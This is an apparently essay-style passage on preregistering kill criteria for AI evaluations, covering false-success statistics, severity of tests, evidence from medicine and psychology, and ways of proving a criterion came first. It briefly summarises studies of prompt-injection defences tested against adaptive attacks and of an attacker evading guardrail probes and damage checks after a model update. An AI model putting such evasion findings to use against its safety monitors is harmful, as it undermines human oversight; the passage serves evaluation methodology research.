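Each combination then has about a 12% chance of exceeding the limit by luck. If the nine results are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.88⁹, or 68%, so the rule would usually kill a defence that met the standard in every combination. If the true rate were 0.25, the risk would be about 7%.

The authors would need about 1,500 documents per combination to reduce the risk of wrongly failing a defence with a true rate of 0.28 to 10%. They could instead require a result to exceed the limit by a stated margin before it counts as a failure, and simulate how often a bad defence would then survive. They should settle this before 2 March, when they freeze the criterion.

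The simulation assumes that sampling is the only source of noise. To test this, the researchers can run the undefended system twice on documents outside the 400 and see how many results change. To check for judge error, they can prepare answers with known correct labels, in versions with and without wording that paraphrasing tends to introduce. If the judge makes more mistakes on one version, they need a different judge, since more documents would not help.

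The analysis code needs a test too. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* ran its analysis program on simulated data with known answers before registration. Rewrite-First could do the same with invented results that include a clear failure, a rate exactly at the limit, a missing combination and an unreadable reply from the judge. One person would decide each verdict from the written rule alone, and the program would have to reach the same verdicts.

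Zhu and Zhang also offer a 24-item checklist for registered evaluations, which covers the noise in repeated readings and how often each gate would pass a sound or a degraded instrument. They tell researchers to write "unmeasured" for any item they cannot fill in. Zhu and Zhang would have had to write this for both of their own thresholds when they froze them.

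## Why deciding in advance limits overclaiming, and how far

A kill criterion relies on the principle that a result supports a claim only if the test could have gone against it. Developers who run the experiment first and then decide what counts as success can fit the condition to the data. If they would have found a way to call almost any result a success, the success they report is very weak evidence for their claim.

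### Risky predictions and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that people can find confirmations for nearly every theory if they look for them. He said that confirmations should count only if they result from "risky predictions", and that a genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it (*Conjectures and Refutations*, 1963, excerpted by Today in Science History).

Popper also proposed a measure of severity, which Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, sets out. If h is the hypothesis, b the background knowledge and e the evidence, then

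severity = p(e given h and b) / p(e given b).

Most published defences, including many that later failed, do well against static attacks. If background knowledge already gives that result a probability of 0.9, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Few survive strong adaptive attacks. If the probability of surviving one is 0.1, the ratio can reach 10. Popper also wanted tests in which the hypothesis and an accepted rival predict different results. For a defence that paraphrases documents, the rival might be that deleting random sentences works just as well.

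Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, treats severity as a property of the whole procedure. In *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), she argues that data warrant a hypothesis only if the data agree with it and the hypothesis would probably not have passed so well if it were false.

The second condition depends on what the researchers would have done with other data. If a bad result would have led them to switch to another model, transform or judge, a false claim would probably have passed too. Mayo calls such practices biasing selection effects. She adds that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not enough. Many developers of the broken defences in earlier sections may have sincerely tried to break their own work, but their attacks were too weak to find the flaws.

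The same reasoning applies to a failed test. A criterion that usually kills sound defences provides little evidence against the ones it kills.

### Twenty chances to succeed

Suppose that a defence is useless and its developers test it on four models under five transforms. Each of the 20 combinations, or cells, has a 5% chance of a false success. If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is

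1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

In Mayo's approach, as Rubin explains it, a single test at the 5% level has a worst-case severity of 0.95. For developers who would publish a success on any of 20 such tests, it is 0.36.

A stricter rule might require success on at least three of the four models under the same transform. For any one transform, the chance of this is

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ = 0.00048.

With five transforms to choose from, it is 1 − (1 − 0.00048)⁵, or about 0.24%.

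The table shows the effect of a strict rule separately from the effect of setting it in advance. The last column assumes that developers would settle for any one success if they found nothing better.

| Rule for claiming success | False claims if fixed in advance | False claims if chosen after the results |
|---|---|---|
| One named cell succeeds | 5% | 64% |
| Any of the 20 cells succeeds | 64% | 64% |
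| Any one transform succeeds on three of four models | 0.24% | 64% |
| One named transform succeeds on three of four models | 0.05% | 64% |

The fall from 64% to 0.24% comes entirely from the stricter rule. Registering the loose rule would leave the rate at 64%, although readers would know that there were 20 cells. Registering the strict rule in advance prevents the developers from abandoning it when their results fail it. Otherwise, they could report three models out of four when the results allowed it and the best single cell when the results did not. Their error rate would then be that of the loosest rule they were willing to use.

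A strict rule need not reject many good defences. If a working defence has an independent 80% chance of passing each cell, it has an 82% chance of meeting a rule that requires passes on at least three of four models under a named transform. It has only about a 1% chance of meeting a rule that requires passes in all 20 cells.

Real cells are rarely independent, because they share prompts, a judge and often training data. This changes both figures, and whether they rise or fall depends on which cells resemble each other.

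| Relation between cells | Any of the 20 cells succeeds | Any transform succeeds on three of four models |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 64% | 0.24% |
| All 20 succeed or fail together | 5% | 5% |
| The four models always agree under a given transform | 23% | 23% |
| Each model gives one result under all five transforms | 19% | 0.05% |

When the models always agree, the three-of-four rule produces false claims almost 100 times as often as it would if their results were independent. Four closely related models, such as the Qwen models in the Fool's Gold tests, may therefore add little protection.

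Developers can use their data to estimate how often their whole rule would pass a defence that has no effect. For each prompt, they randomly decide whether to swap the defended and undefended results, moving all 20 cells together. They repeat this many times and count how often the results pass the rule. Moving the cells together accounts for correlation from shared prompts, but the method would not reveal a judge that misreads the defence's wording.

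Small samples can also produce an impressive pattern by chance. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) tested an AI agent that looks for security flaws in software. A pilot ran the full agent and four versions that each lacked one control, three times each. Every run of the full agent scored above every run of the version that lacked a stage for verifying findings. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these one group lies entirely above the other. Chance alone would therefore separate a given pair of versions 10% of the time. Five versions make ten pairs, so chance would separate one pair on average, and the pilot separated exactly one.

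Moutesidis then fixed the design of a larger test in a dated document and ran the agent ten times with the verification stage and ten times without. The median share of reported findings judged genuine was 0.471 with the stage and 0.353 without it (p = 0.0087). This is better evidence than the pilot, although a language model judged the findings and the planned human check was pending.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

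The calculation shows how much selection could distort results, but not how much it does in practice. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered the main outcome of the later trials in advance. Twelve of these trials found significant benefits on other heart-related outcomes, so researchers who were free to choose the outcome afterwards could have reported many more successes.

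Other changes around 2000 could explain the fall. Standard treatment had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better, and earlier trials may already have found the most effective drugs. Kaplan and Irvin found that industry sponsorship made no difference and that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed. This rules out two explanations but does not isolate the effect of registration.

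For a registered report, a journal reviews the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish whatever the result. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles from the same period that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

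Some of this gap may reflect the choice of topic. Researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, and 41 of the 71 were replications. But even the original studies among the registered reports had a success rate of only 50%. The 96% figure is also suspicious on its own. If nobody had selected results, the average study would have needed a 96% chance of detecting its effect even with every hypothesis true, and few psychology studies are that sensitive.

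Registered reports both fix the analysis in advance and guarantee publication, so the comparison cannot show how much of the effect comes from each. A researcher who only registers a kill criterion fixes the analysis but has no guarantee of publication.

Machine-learning researchers tried a similar format in workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers judged proposals without results, and researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments. The workshops showed that the format can work in machine learning, but they had no matched group of ordinary papers, so we can't tell from them how much it reduces overclaiming.

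### Whether the date should matter

Some philosophers and statisticians deny that the evidence for a hypothesis depends on whether someone proposed it before or after seeing the data. Under the likelihood principle, the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. Mayo replies that people who have seen the data can easily construct a hypothesis to fit them, even when the original hypothesis is true.

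The two sides differ less in practice when developers publish all 20 cells, because readers can weigh the failures alongside the successes. If developers publish only the best cell, a supporter of the likelihood principle also has a problem. The relevant probability is then the chance that the best of 20 results would look this good, and nobody can calculate it without knowing about the other 19.

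Rubin argues that preregistration does not help readers judge how severe a test was in Popper's sense. Popper's ratio has no term for how the researchers found the evidence or chose the hypothesis. A hypothesis picked because it fitted the data could still pass a severe test if other scientists agree that the evidence was unexpected and that an accepted rival predicted something else. Popper did write of refutation criteria "laid down beforehand", but Rubin points out that Popper considered such agreements open to revision.

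Rubin also argues that extra tests do not raise the error rate of a claim that concerns only one of them. A claim that a defence works on model B in French has a 5% error rate, however many other cells the developers tried. This is correct for the test itself, but readers usually learn of the claim because the test succeeded. If every defence in a field were useless, every published success would be false even though each test had a 5% error rate. Most defence papers also make claims that cover much more than one cell.

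Rubin's other criticism is harder to answer. Many supporters of preregistration allow researchers to depart from the plan when the data reveal a problem. Nobody knows how often they would have done so if the data had been different, so the error rate of the whole procedure is unknown. One solution is to base the official verdict on the original rule and report any improved analysis beside it. Panossian did this when rank scoring turned out to be a harsher test than expected.

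A dated list of changes to the research plan also helps, because readers can concentrate on the later ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of AI models that recommend nonexistent software packages, lists 20. The researchers made 13 before their first live check of the package registries and six more before they had seen any results by group. The last was a safety check added after the analysis. However, the dates come from the researchers' own records.

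### Poor theories, lost exploration and shelved results

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is informative about a theory only if the statistical model represents the theory well. Choosing the test in advance does not correct a poor match, and preregistration may lead readers to trust a bad theory more.

The objection is weaker when the claim is that a defence lowers the attack rate, because developers can show this without knowing why the defence works. But it applies fully when the measure does not fit the claim. In He's thesis on building regulations, the fixed scoring rule counted none of the 18 answers that repeated a planted value as current law. Registering such a rule stops the researcher from changing it but does not make it a better measure.

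A faulty experimental setup causes a similar problem. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, compared two language models at writing extra tests for software. Otterson had frozen the hypotheses and success criteria, and had declared that a null result would be publishable. An early analysis found a difference between the models with p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Nearly all of that difference came from a limit on output length that had silently cut off the more verbose model's replies. The corrected analysis did not support the hypothesis. A hostile review of the finished analysis found the error. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not have caught it, because the p-value would have stayed tiny even after a correction for a million comparisons.

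Preregistration may also discourage exploration, because researchers may ignore findings they did not plan for. In principle, they only have to label unplanned findings and test them again. The formula for predicting when a model would learn to copy patterns came from looking back over 80 finished runs, and the author then tested it on new ones. Preregistration could still discourage exploration if reviewers treat unregistered findings as worthless. Registering can also take little effort. *LuthorSQL* (2026), on a model that turns questions into database queries, gives commit times for two rounds of tuning, and the results followed the registrations by five minutes and three minutes. But researchers who register this quickly may not have thought much about their predictions.

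Preregistration also does not stop authors from leaving bad results unpublished. Suppose 20 teams each register one test of a useless defence, and journals publish only the successes. The chance that at least one false success appears is again 64%, even though every team followed its own rule. If a registration is public, others can at least ask what happened to the experiment, which they can't do with a private registration because they don't know it exists.

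Registered reports solve the problem for the studies a journal accepts. They also raise the fear, which Campbell and Gustafson (2017) consider legitimate in *Conditional Equivalence Testing*, that journals will become a "dumping ground" for unclear results. To prevent this, journals usually require a sample large enough to give a 90% (sometimes 80%) chance of detecting the expected effect. Campbell and Gustafson object that this disadvantages researchers with little money, and that others can assume a larger effect to make an affordable sample look adequate.

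They propose a standard like the one for a negative benchmark note. Under this standard, a null result counts as negative only if its confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

### Proving that the criterion came first

The argument for an early criterion assumes that it really was early. Recent papers offer different kinds of proof.

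| Form of commitment | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full text in a third party's registry | The text and its date | That the authors had not yet seen results |
| Hash in a third party's registry, file released later | That the released file existed by that date | The same, and that the authors did not register other versions |
| Hash and file kept by the authors | That the file matches the hash | When the authors wrote the file |
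| Authors' own code repository | The order of changes in the released copy | That the authors did not alter the dates or history |
| Criterion and result in the same commit | That the authors recorded both | Which came first |

A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so researchers can publish the hash first and reveal the file later. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), on detecting unusual graphs, registered hashes of its study files with OSF, a public registry, at four points between 13 and 16 October 2026. The first registration fixed the plan. The registrations are now public, so anyone can check the released plan against the first hash. The evidence for what changed between those points, and for when later follow-up work was done, is in private records.

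A hash is much weaker evidence when no third party has recorded it. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and file times for 16 registration documents, but the times come from the researchers' own computer. They concede that depositing the files now "cannot prove when a document was written". Their session logs give some support for the file times, since the first relevant query to a model came nine minutes after the first document.

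In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) also hashed the exact sentences the paper would print after each outcome. Xun tried to make a small language model use causal information that it held but ignored. Success required a measure of the model's bias to fall to 0.08 or below. It stayed at 0.38, and Xun reported the failure as the plan required. The hashes used MD5, an old method that offers weaker protection against a dishonest author than a modern one would, because people can deliberately create two different files with the same MD5 hash.

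Code repositories date each saved change. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) argues that these dates stop an honest researcher from revising a prediction without leaving evidence. But Git, the standard software for such repositories, lets users set the dates and rewrite the history, so a dishonest researcher could revise a prediction in a private repository without leaving a trace. The researchers also wrote a program to block publication if the registration came too late, but they never connected it.

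*Layered Mutability* (2026) describes its registration as "self-asserted" until an independent archive holds the records. The decision rule appears in its repository two days before the run, and a correction that brought the verdict script into line with that rule appears 42 seconds after the verdict. Researchers can also match their wording to the strength of their proof. In *The Recall Trap* (2026), a paper on finding relevant code for AI programmers, the researchers committed one design on the same day they first saw the main result. Only their logs showed which came first, so they called that part "design-committed" and reserved "pre-registered" for the parts with stronger proof.

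The most detailed record is in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026). Shire and Kim studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts, and tested whether they still work after a developer updates the model. One registered hypothesis was that no single attacker could evade two automatic checks for damage. An attacker who controlled the update evaded both for one of three harm categories, in three of five training runs, and they recorded the hypothesis as refuted. They then devised a further check that caught every such case, but labelled it post hoc and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

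Their registry has 137 entries, 107 of which state a prediction. For two successful predictions, the registration and the result first appear in the same commit, so the repository cannot show which came first. Neither prediction supports a claim in the main text. Of the 88 predictions that support a claim in the paper or its supplement, 83 have a commit dated before the recorded run, two do not, and three have no recorded run time. *LuthorSQL* has a similar problem with one registration, and its researchers say they will use an external registry in future.

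A shared commit does not show that anyone wrote the prediction after the result. Shire and Kim recorded 32 predictions as failed, unsupported or refuted, and researchers who invented predictions to match their results would have little reason to include so many failures. The 69 successes include 17 that Shire and Kim classify as mathematical identities or routine checks. Excluding such entries, 52 of 86 predictions succeeded, or 60%. The repository is private, and its server logs are available only on request, so readers must still take most of the dates on trust.

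Even a reliable timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain date. The researchers might already have run the experiment, or registered several conflicting criteria and revealed the convenient one. Testing on something that did not exist at registration can address the first doubt. For example, Qwen3.8-27B came out after Russinovich had fixed the Fool's Gold recipe, and Panossian used random numbers that a public source released after the plan's timestamp. Rewrite-First could add a model released after 2 March, or test documents that an outside group writes after that date. Researchers could address the second doubt by using a registry that publicly lists all their registrations, including those they never mention in a paper.
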